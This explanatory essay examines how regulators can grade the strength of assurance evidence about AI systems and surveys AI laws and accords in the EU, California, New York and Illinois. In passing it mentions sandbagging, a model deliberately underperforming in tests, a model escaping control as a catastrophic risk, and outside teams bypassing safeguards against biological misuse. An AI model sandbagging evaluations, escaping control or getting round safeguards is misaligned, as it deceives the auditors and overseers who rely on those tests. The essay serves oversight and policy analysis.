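# Grading the strength of assurance evidence in AI regulation

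## What assurance evidence is and what a grade of it measures

Assurance evidence is anything offered to justify confidence in a claim about an AI system or its developer. It can be anything from a signed letter to a mathematical proof. AI companies offer it to regulators and customers, most of whom cannot inspect the systems themselves. Accountants and safety engineers have long had rules for weighing such evidence. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a paper on checking AI designs, says that assurance methods for AI have multiplied but that the field still lacks a framework for classifying how strong their evidence is.

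A regulator might have five documents about one AI model. The first is a signed letter from the chief executive stating that the company followed its own safety policy. The second is an outside auditor's report. The third is a testing team's account of six weeks spent trying to get the model to help with a cyberattack. The fourth is a proof that one piece of control software can never pass on a forbidden command. The fifth is a message, signed by a chip, stating which model was running on a certain server on a certain morning. Even if all five are honest and accurate, the regulator still has to decide how much each is worth, and for what purpose.

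### Claims, arguments and five kinds of evidence

The purpose is the claim, the exact statement that the evidence has to support. "The deployed model is the one the auditors tested" could be shown to be true or false, but "the model is safe" is too loose to check. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. The chip's message supports a claim about what was running that morning, but concluding that "this service will not harm its users" takes several more steps, and each can fail.

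ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, separates claims by time. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or results already obtained is true. Validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Most of the evidence a regulator has about an AI system describes the past, even though much of what the regulator wants to know is how the system will perform in future.

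The five documents represent the kinds of evidence that regulators and buyers meet most often. Self-attestation is a developer's own formal statement, vouched for by an executive, that it meets a requirement. A third-party audit is an examination against stated criteria by a body independent of the developer and its customers. A red-team result is the outcome of a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm. Formal verification is a proof that a precise mathematical description of a system satisfies a precisely written property. Hardware attestation, which has little to do with self-attestation despite the shared word, is a report of what software or model is running on a machine, signed with a cryptographic key held in a chip.

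Two of these five labels name who is vouching, and the other three name a method. A developer can red-team its own model, and an auditor can use several methods at once. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of leading developers that include red-teaming and, in their most demanding form, hardware attestation. Ranking all five on one scale therefore mixes up who is vouching with the method they use.

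*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, classifies assurance differently. It puts audit and formal verification under "compliance assurance", which compares a system with an existing standard, and red-teaming under "risk assurance", which starts from an open question about how a system works and what could go wrong. A clean result in compliance assurance therefore means that the system met the standard, whereas in risk assurance it means that these particular testers looked and did not find a problem.

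### First, second and third parties

ISO classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. A first-party assessor is the organisation that provides the product or is itself being assessed. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in what is being assessed. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

A consultant whom the developer hires and controls is doing first-party work, so a red team that the developer tightly controls by contract does not count as outside scrutiny. ISO/IEC classify regulators as second parties, not third parties, along with purchasers and consumer groups, because they represent the interests of users.

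ISO also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An audit firm that depends on developers' fees but isn't controlled by any developer could meet the definition of independence even though its impartiality is in doubt.

### Risk, evidence and safety are three scales

A grade for an AI system might measure how much harm a failure could do, how strong the assurance evidence is, or how safe the system is, and people often confuse the three.

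Risk class, or the potential for harm, determines how much evidence a regulator should demand. Under the EU's Common Criteria scheme for certifying IT products (text on EUR-Lex), certification bodies should ensure that the assurance level an applicant chooses matches the risk of the product's intended use. A high risk class is therefore a reason to ask for strong evidence, but it doesn't show that such evidence exists.

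European law distinguishes unusually clearly between evidence and safety. Under the EU Cybersecurity Act (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025), an assurance level indicates how thoroughly a product was evaluated "but as such does not measure the security" of the product. A recital in the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2019/881* (2019), adds that even a high level of certification cannot guarantee complete security.

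The strength of assurance evidence is separate from both a system's safety and its risk class. Suppose auditors spend a year inside a developer, with access to everything including the model's weights, and find that its safeguards against biological misuse fail on every third attempt. The risk class is high and the system's safety is poor, but the evidence is strong because the auditors saw the failures themselves and can repeat them. Brundage and colleagues allow for this case, noting that an auditor could reach a high-assurance conclusion that safeguards are very poor. Most of their examples are favourable findings, because they reasonably expect the auditor and company to cooperate and the company to fix problems before publication, but this makes it easy to misread "high assurance" as "very safe". Conversely, a spelling checker may be harmless even if the only evidence is a one-page declaration,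 and its low risk class means that stronger evidence isn't needed.

### What makes evidence strong

Relevance comes first, because even solid evidence is useless if it supports the wrong claim. FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), the British version of the international standard on audit evidence, gives an example. An auditor can check whether a company has overstated what it owes by going through the bills in its books. The same check can't show whether the company has understated what it owes, because the missing bills are not in the books. Similarly, an auditor who examines every training run that a developer disclosed has not tested the claim that there were no others.

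An assessor needs access to the model as well as independence from its provider. Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some of its internals, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) uses the term "audit gap" for the mismatch between the access that a rule's accepted evidence presupposes and the access an outsider can get. A provider may satisfy the letter of such a rule with documents even though nobody outside the company can check the claim those documents are meant to support.

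Coverage is the share of the relevant system, conditions and organisation that the evidence reaches. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, which applies to auditors of American listed companies, results from items picked because they look suspicious or important cannot be extended to the items left unexamined. Red teams choose their attacks in much the same way, so forty successes in a thousand attempts do not imply a 4% failure rate in ordinary use.

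Reproducibility means that someone else can repeat the check and get the same answer. *Position* calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if it goes further than the structure of its evidence allows. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a protocol for auditing AI agents that includes a highly reproducible check. Its deterministic verifier is a small program that anyone can run on any machine without the audited party's help.

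Resistance to deception is a separate matter from accuracy, since evidence can be good at exposing mistakes and bad at exposing lies. The same protocol builds this resistance up in stages:

- Logging takes away the agent's discretion over its own record.
- Signatures and outside witnesses stop the operator and the provider from altering that record once they have committed to it.
- Attestation stops the provider from fabricating the record before that point.

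If an attacker compromises the root of the attestation, nothing in the chain helps, so even the highest grade on the scale is not a guarantee.

Assurance evidence can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it and users' behaviour change. The PCAOB sets a similar limit on evidence from watching a process at work: the observation holds only for that moment, and people may work differently when observed. That rule was written with staff counting stock in mind. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to investigate a similar problem in AI models, "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms in tests.

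*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* argues against averaging these properties into a grade. An adversary who defeats an audit on any one axis has defeated the whole audit, so the audit is no stronger than its weakest axis, and a weighted sum overstates the assurance it provides. This argument makes the strong assumption that equal labels on different axes stand for comparable levels of difficulty. In PCAOB's *Evaluating relevance and reliability of audit evidence obtained from external sources*, the regulator's staff are more permissive. They observe that the more relevant information may not be the most reliable, and they let auditors compensate with additional evidence. The weakest-axis rule seems right when an adversary can choose where to attack, and adding evidence seems right when nobody is exploiting the gaps.

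### The likelihood ratio

There is a way to state the strength of evidence in one number. Take the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and divide it by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. This is the likelihood ratio, and it turns old odds into new ones:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on arguing for the safety of engineered systems, traces the idea to the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Good measured the "weight of evidence" as the logarithm of the ratio.

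The percentages in this example are invented. A regulator thinks there is an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) that a developer complies with a rule. An estimated 95% of compliant firms and 80% of non-compliant firms would sign an attestation. In an audit, 90% of compliant firms and 30% of non-compliant firms would pass.

| What the regulator learns | If compliant | If not compliant | Likelihood ratio | Probability of compliance afterwards |
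|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm signs | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | about 83% |
| The firm does not sign | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 50% |
| The firm passes the audit | 90% | 30% | 3 | about 92% |
| The firm fails the audit | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | about 36% |

The signature multiplies the odds by 1.19, from 4:1 to 4.75:1, which raises the probability by three percentage points. The effect is small because nearly everyone signs. The audit triples the odds, from 4:1 to 12:1, so on Good's logarithmic scale it weighs about six times as much as the signature. A refusal to sign changes the regulator's estimate a lot. Under the FRC's standard, auditors already treat management's refusal to provide a requested statement as audit evidence.

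Some writers measure the change in probability instead. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which is about structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough, treats the change from prior to posterior probability as an indication of the evidence's weight. This helps in deciding whether an audit is worth commissioning, but it makes the grade depend on the grader's starting opinion. With the same likelihood ratio of 3, the invented audit adds twelve percentage points for a regulator who starts at 80% and less than one for a regulator who starts at 99%.

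Real figures are scarce, especially for the denominator, because measuring how often non-compliant firms pass requires identifying those firms by other means. Bloomfield and Rushby find rough judgements of low, medium and high useful enough, and in most cases do not recommend putting numbers on these quantities. Even without numbers, a regulator can ask how likely the company would have been to produce any given document if the claim had been false.

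### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022), the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, defines both in terms of "engagement risk", the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the risk may be higher and the procedures are fewer, but the result must still raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". Neither definition contains a number. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* points out that the risk never falls to nil, so even reasonable assurance is not certainty.

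A reader can usually tell reasonable assurance from limited assurance by the wording. Reasonable assurance is given as a positive opinion, such as "in our view, the company followed its release procedure." Limited assurance is given in the negative, such as "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the company did not follow its release procedure." The negative form is only as reliable as the search behind it, and a short, narrow search will often find nothing. Brundage and colleagues put limited assurance at the bottom of their proposed AI Assurance Levels. They give a sample conclusion in the negative form, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

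The standard also classifies engagements by who does the measuring. In an "attestation engagement" (a third sense of "attestation"), someone else, often the company, does the measuring and the practitioner checks the result. In a "direct engagement", the practitioner does the measuring. In AI, an auditor who reviews a developer's own safety tests is doing an attestation engagement, and one who runs new tests is doing a direct engagement. Either can end in limited or reasonable assurance, so a regulator cannot tell from the grade alone who ran the tests.

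### How financial auditors rank evidence by source

Financial auditing also has an explicit ranking of evidence. FRC's standard contains five generalisations:

- Evidence from independent sources outside the company is more reliable.
- Evidence from inside the company is more reliable when the company's controls over it work.
- What auditors obtain directly beats what they obtain indirectly or by inference.
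- Documents beat oral statements.
- Originals beat copies.

The PCAOB has a similar list. Most of these rules are based on the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is false. For example, a company in trouble can more easily give a reassuring account itself than get its bank to confirm one.

The British text warns that the generalisations in its list have "important exceptions". An independent source may not know the subject, and an expert hired by management may lack objectivity. The PCAOB's rule accounts for the first exception by favouring a source that is both knowledgeable and independent. The requirement for knowledge matters a good deal for AI, because the people who understand a new model best tend to work for the company that made it.

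Some of the other rules would change how a regulator reads the five documents. Under AS 1105, questioning a company's staff is never enough alone to support a conclusion that a control works. More evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so ten more letters from the same chief executive would give the regulator no more assurance than the first. When two sources conflict, the auditor must do the work needed to resolve the conflict and cannot simply prefer the higher-ranking source. Under the FRC's standard, consistent evidence from different sources, or of different types, ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items considered individually.

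A newer American rule covers electronic information that a company receives from outside sources and passes to its auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and either test whether the company modified it or test the controls over its handling. The rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (WICPA, *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments*, 2025). An outside laboratory's test results would call for the same care if they arrived in a developer's own slide deck.

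The IAASB, the board that writes the international rules, is revising them. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would strengthen the requirements for judging relevance and reliability and update the definition of audit evidence for digital records. The board is taking comments until 15 December 2026 and, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), aims to finish the new standards in the last quarter of 2027. It chose to keep the rules general rather than write separate ones for each technology.

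## What AI laws and accords accept as evidence

Financial auditors have a published ranking of evidence, but AI law has almost nothing like it. AI laws set out what a developer must document, who must check it, and how large or dangerous a system must be before these duties apply. They seldom specify how much a regulator should trust the resulting documents. The laws differ in what evidence a developer must supply, who must produce it, whether one kind outranks another, and what happens when two pieces conflict.

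### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, relies on conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it. The Act applies this to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. One is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants or assessing asylum applications. The other is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as lifts and medical devices.

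Article 43 of the EU AI Act determines who checks that a system complies. In seven of the eight areas of use listed in Annex III, the provider does its own assessment, under a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its quality-management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to see the documentation before the system goes on sale.

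In the eighth area, biometrics such as face recognition, the type of assessment depends on whether the provider has applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A biometrics provider that has applied the relevant standards in full may choose between internal control and a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state designates to carry out assessments. A provider that has applied them only in part, or has no standard to apply, must use a notified body. AI in products such as lifts goes through the procedure for that product, with the AI Act's requirements added.

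Two systems in the same risk class can need very different evidence. Software that assesses asylum applications and software that recognises faces are both "high-risk" in law, but the provider of the asylum software never needs a notified body. Under the rule for biometrics, a good standard can also substitute for an independent assessor. A standard makes self-assessment more precise by giving the provider definite criteria, but the provider still has an interest in passing.

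Where a notified body does take part, Annex VII of the Act has it start with the provider's documentation and gives it access to the training and testing data. If that is not enough, it can demand more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after exhausting all other reasonable ways of checking. National authorities must meet a similar condition before they can see a high-risk system's source code.

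Other evidence can override a declaration of conformity. National authorities can evaluate a system that appears to present a risk and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. They can also act under Article 82 when they find that a system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

Most of this system is not yet in operation. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, had postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

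### General-purpose models and the EU code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, offers a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Providers that do not sign it must show compliance by other adequate means.

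The code's safety chapter lists many kinds of evaluation, including question sets, red-teaming, and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It doesn't rank them, but it sets conditions that any evaluation should meet. The result should not be an artefact of the test, it should hold outside the test, and someone else should be able to reproduce it.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exemptions. One applies when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that meets conditions in the code. The other applies when the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough but found none. A developer using the second exemption must take account of the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Rules rarely count missing evidence against a developer in this way. However,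 the developer decides how much weight to give the uncertainty and has an obvious reason to give it little.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider, and if these are insufficient to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office can then order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and the Commission can fine the provider. If a developer's report and an outside evaluator's findings disagree, the AI Office can therefore get a third opinion, although neither the Act nor the code contains a rule for which of the first two to prefer.

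### Published frameworks in California and New York

At first, American state laws on frontier AI accepted the developer's own account as evidence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places more duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping control.

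With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much third-party evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The act prohibits materially false statements about any of this.

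The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the state acts, calls this a self-described policy commitment, not an audit mandate. The developer must also publish the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the results of the assessments made under its own framework. No clause expressly requires it to publish a less favourable conclusion that an outside laboratory reached in other work. The ban on misleading statements might cover a serious omission of this kind, but it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

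*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that without third-party verification the state risks enforcing the law only in fairly egregious cases. It also objects that companies' commitments do not have to be sufficient, so a company could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about the risks the law covers. ARI adds that a company can drop a commitment simply by publishing a new policy. That is a little unfair, since the act also requires the company to publish a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept it.

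These criticisms concern different scales. Verification would strengthen the evidence that a developer follows its framework, and a minimum standard would make the framework safer. If a framework required almost nothing, even a perfect audit would provide strong evidence only that the developer had met those few requirements.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's basic approach. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. The report's reasons are that companies hold most of the technical expertise, AI changes quickly, and legislators who act early may entrench bad rules. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but the law's provision for verification is much weaker, because officials mostly receive summaries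 and incident reports that the companies wrote. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered. The act has no similar test for the evidence that covered developers supply.

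The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of SB 53's evidence duties almost word for word, though it requires the framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail". The governor signed this text on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It replaced a version that the legislature passed in 2025, which ARI praised for requiring reasonable safety protocols. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final version omits the third-party audit that earlier drafts contained.

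New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office could in principle specify what a detailed description has to contain, so New York's evidence rules are less settled than California's.

### What an Illinois auditor must conclude

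Illinois was the first American state to require an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The act copies most of the duties in California's law and adds an annual independent audit for large frontier developers, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from developers' own documentation to independent verification.

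The auditor verifies compliance with Section 10 of the act, which requires developers to publish a framework, follow it and report on new models. The audit report must state whether the developer "has substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methodology and the information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign to certify the results.

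None of these items is a conclusion about whether a model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework and excellent record-keeping could get a clean report. Another part of Section 10 may bring the auditor somewhat closer to assessing safety. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and on a plain reading, an audit of compliance with the whole section includes that prohibition. An auditor who takes it seriously would have to check whether the developer's published risk summaries are accurate, which might require looking at test results as well as procedures. The act doesn't specify how far an auditor should go.

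The audit clause also doesn't state how confident the auditor must be. "Substantially" limits only how much non-compliance the auditor can overlook, so an auditor could reach the same finding of substantial compliance after a week of interviews or six months of testing. The clause doesn't mention either of the two standard strengths of conclusion, limited and reasonable assurance.

Some of the wording suggests reasonable assurance, the stronger level. The auditor has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and in American accounting "generally accepted auditing standards" are the standards for auditing financial statements, which require reasonable assurance. The report must also describe *whether* the developer complied, and the negative wording of limited assurance, that nothing came to the auditor's attention, does not meet that requirement very well. But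 accountants wrote those standards for accounts, and there is no long-established equivalent for frontier AI frameworks. Reasonable assurance is probably the better reading, but a developer and its auditor could plausibly settle on less unless the Attorney General objects.

An auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may, however, forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder for anyone else to repeat the auditor's checks. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and sends that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, so the officials who have to judge the evidence start with less of it than the auditor had.

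Timing will also limit the first reports. The framework and audit duties begin on the same day, so the first auditors may have only a short record under Illinois law to examine, though many of the same companies will have frameworks under California law by then. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one.

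### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate who may offer an AI audit and what the audit report must contain. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, although Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, calls them audit requirements.

The first law, SB 813, creates a class of designated auditors called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for choosing them, including technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive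 of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early draft that would have given an auditor's approval much more weight than the final rule does. Private bodies designated by the Attorney General would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person rebutted the presumption. A certified company would therefore have had an advantage in every such lawsuit, however superficial the certifier's work. The legislature dropped this version. Under the final rule, the court can examine what the auditor actually did, but developers cannot know in advance how much an audit will help them.

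A later draft of the bill graded AI systems rather than the evidence about them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a new commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum and achieved demonstrable safety outcomes. The draft also ranked assessors, because only the designated organisations, which the committee's analysis calls "effectively super-auditors", would have been qualified to judge the advanced standard. The bill that passed kept this special class of auditor but neither standard.

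The second law, AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026), deals more with the content of evidence. The Government Operations Agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may audit the controls that AI systems need to comply with state law. Each auditor must file a standard operating procedure that explains the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods.

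The audit report must describe its limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available. These disclosures are not a grade, but they give readers much of what they would need to assign one. Readers can easily tell a report based on access to model weights and independent tests from one based on neither. Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting rules by following their profession's attestation standards instead, if the report addresses the required subject matter. Those standards have a developed scheme of assurance levels, so accountants' reports may be easier to grade than those of specialist AI auditors, who are likely to know more about the models.

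### Voluntary accords and federal proposals

American federal law imposes no comparable duty to undergo an audit. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. On 29 September, he and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

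The two-page accord describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

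The four layers rank responsibility within a company, not strength of evidence, although each layer checks the ones before it. The external auditor ranks above the internal team because it is more independent, and the board committee ranks above both even though it will usually know least about the technology. The committee would receive any conflicting findings, and its job is to make sure that the company fixes any problems. Nothing in the four layers requires it to prefer the external auditor's account, or to tell the public that the auditor and the internal team disagreed.

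Proposals for federal legislation differ mainly in who would produce the evidence. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme that advanced developers must join. Using SB 53 as a national standard, which ARI argued against, would leave companies to produce most of the evidence. Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026 and summarised in the Californian committee's analysis, would have developers engage a qualified independent evaluator with access to unredacted risk reports and the most capable models. In September, Newsom was still calling on the federal government to adopt national rules.

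The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is international but no more binding than the White House accord. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both accords, while Google and Meta signed only the White House one. "Where appropriate" leaves open who decides whether testing is appropriate, so a buyer can't infer from a company's signature that any particular model has had an outside test.

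The British government has concentrated on the supply of assessors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) favours professional certification for people who assess AI systems, and proposes work on their skills, access to information, and new methods of assessment. It imposes no duty on developers. Like California's register, it would give buyers better reason to trust an assessor, but would not show them how much a given assessment had established.

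### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Status | Evidence and who produces it | Ranking of evidence | When evidence conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Technical file, usually assessed by the provider; a notified body in some cases | Partial: a notified body must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it | Authorities can investigate and order correction or withdrawal |
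| EU code of practice | Voluntary; AI Office enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Evaluations by the developer and, with exemptions, by outsiders | None between methods; missing outside tests add uncertainty | AI Office can evaluate the model |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Framework and reports by the developer | None | No specific rule |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Framework and reports by the developer | None | No specific rule; new office can make rules |
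| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | As in California, plus an annual outside audit | None stated; refers to auditing standards | Auditor describes deviations; Attorney General can sue |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Voluntary audits by designated organisations | None between kinds; an audit is relevant but not conclusive in court | Court decides |
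| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; register due by 1 January 2029 | Reports by registered auditors | None; auditor must disclose gaps | No specific rule |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Internal checks and an external audit | None; layers of responsibility | Board committee oversees remedies |
| Paris Call | Signed 9 November 2026; voluntary | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None | No specific rule |
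| UK roadmap | Published September 2025; policy only | No duty on developers | None; plans to certify assessors | No specific rule |

### Where the texts do rank evidence

Most of these texts classify developers, systems or assessors rather than evidence. The American state laws classify developers by computing power and revenue, and the EU AI Act classifies systems by use. SB 813 and the British roadmap identify a better class of assessor. No instrument in the table ranks a red-team result above or below a mathematical proof or a signed report from a chip. There are a few exceptions to the pattern.

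The clearest example of graded evidence is the sequence of steps for notified bodies in the EU. A notified body that doubts the provider's tests must run its own instead, much as financial auditors prefer direct evidence. The remaining steps are ordered by how intrusive they are. Assessors get the model's parameters last because giving access burdens the provider, and the drafters evidently thought assessors could use that access to settle questions they could not settle from documents. A regulator that starts with the weakest evidence and stops once it is satisfied saves everyone money. This works well when the provider makes honest mistakes that show up in its documents, but badly when the documents are convincing and false, because the assessor then has no reason to go further.

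The California, New York and Illinois acts all let developers meet some or all of their duties by following a suitable federal regime instead. In California and New York, the federal rules must match the state's on incident reporting. Illinois also requires the federal regime to include independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. If a federal law matched the states' incident-reporting rules but required no audits, developers could follow it in place of those rules in California and New York, but not in place of the Illinois act, because no amount of self-reporting under the federal law would meet the audit requirement.

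The Illinois act may also adopt a full ranking of evidence by referring to generally accepted auditing standards, which rank sources of evidence and require an auditor to resolve conflicts between them. If the phrase has its usual accounting meaning, an auditor in Illinois who finds that the developer's test results contradict an outside laboratory's must resolve the conflict, not just report both results. If it means only that auditors should be professional and careful, the ranking doesn't apply. The legislature may not have considered which meaning it intended, though the answer could determine how useful the first audits are.

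Developers and outside evaluators will probably disagree frequently, because they often test different versions of a model, with different access and for different lengths of time. If a developer reports that its safeguards stop nearly all attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and an outside team bypasses them in an afternoon, the EU's AI Office could run its own tests. In California, the disagreement might never become public. In Illinois, it would matter to the audit if it showed that the developer had deviated from its framework or that a published statement was misleading.

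Anthropic's proposed federal framework, so far only a company's suggestion, addresses disagreement between developer and evaluator most directly. The independent evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report, covering its rigour and its redactions, and would state whether it disagreed with any key claim, especially the overall level of risk. The developer could generally not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information. The proposal sets no rule for whose view should prevail, but a regulator could at least see exactly where the two disagree.

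## Self-attestation by the developer

Most AI laws rely at some point on self-attestation, the developer's own formal statement that it meets a requirement. It is too early to know how well this works under frontier AI laws, but American defence contractors have had to attest to their own cybersecurity for about ten years, and government inspectors have checked some of their claims.

### From the requirement to the penalty

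An attestation starts with a requirement. For example, defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information must follow 110 security requirements, known as SP 800-171, from the American standards agency NIST. A contractor's staff score its networks against the list, starting at 110 and deducting one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, so the score can be as low as −203.

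An "affirming official" at the company then vouches for the result. Ancitus' *Affirmations & Continuous Compliance*, a vendor's guide to the rules, quotes the legal definition of this official as the senior representative who is responsible for the company's compliance and has the authority to affirm it. The company files the result in a federal database, so the government has a dated record of what the company claimed. The rule's text on CustomsMobile requires even the simplest filing to include the date, the scope of the assessment and the result.

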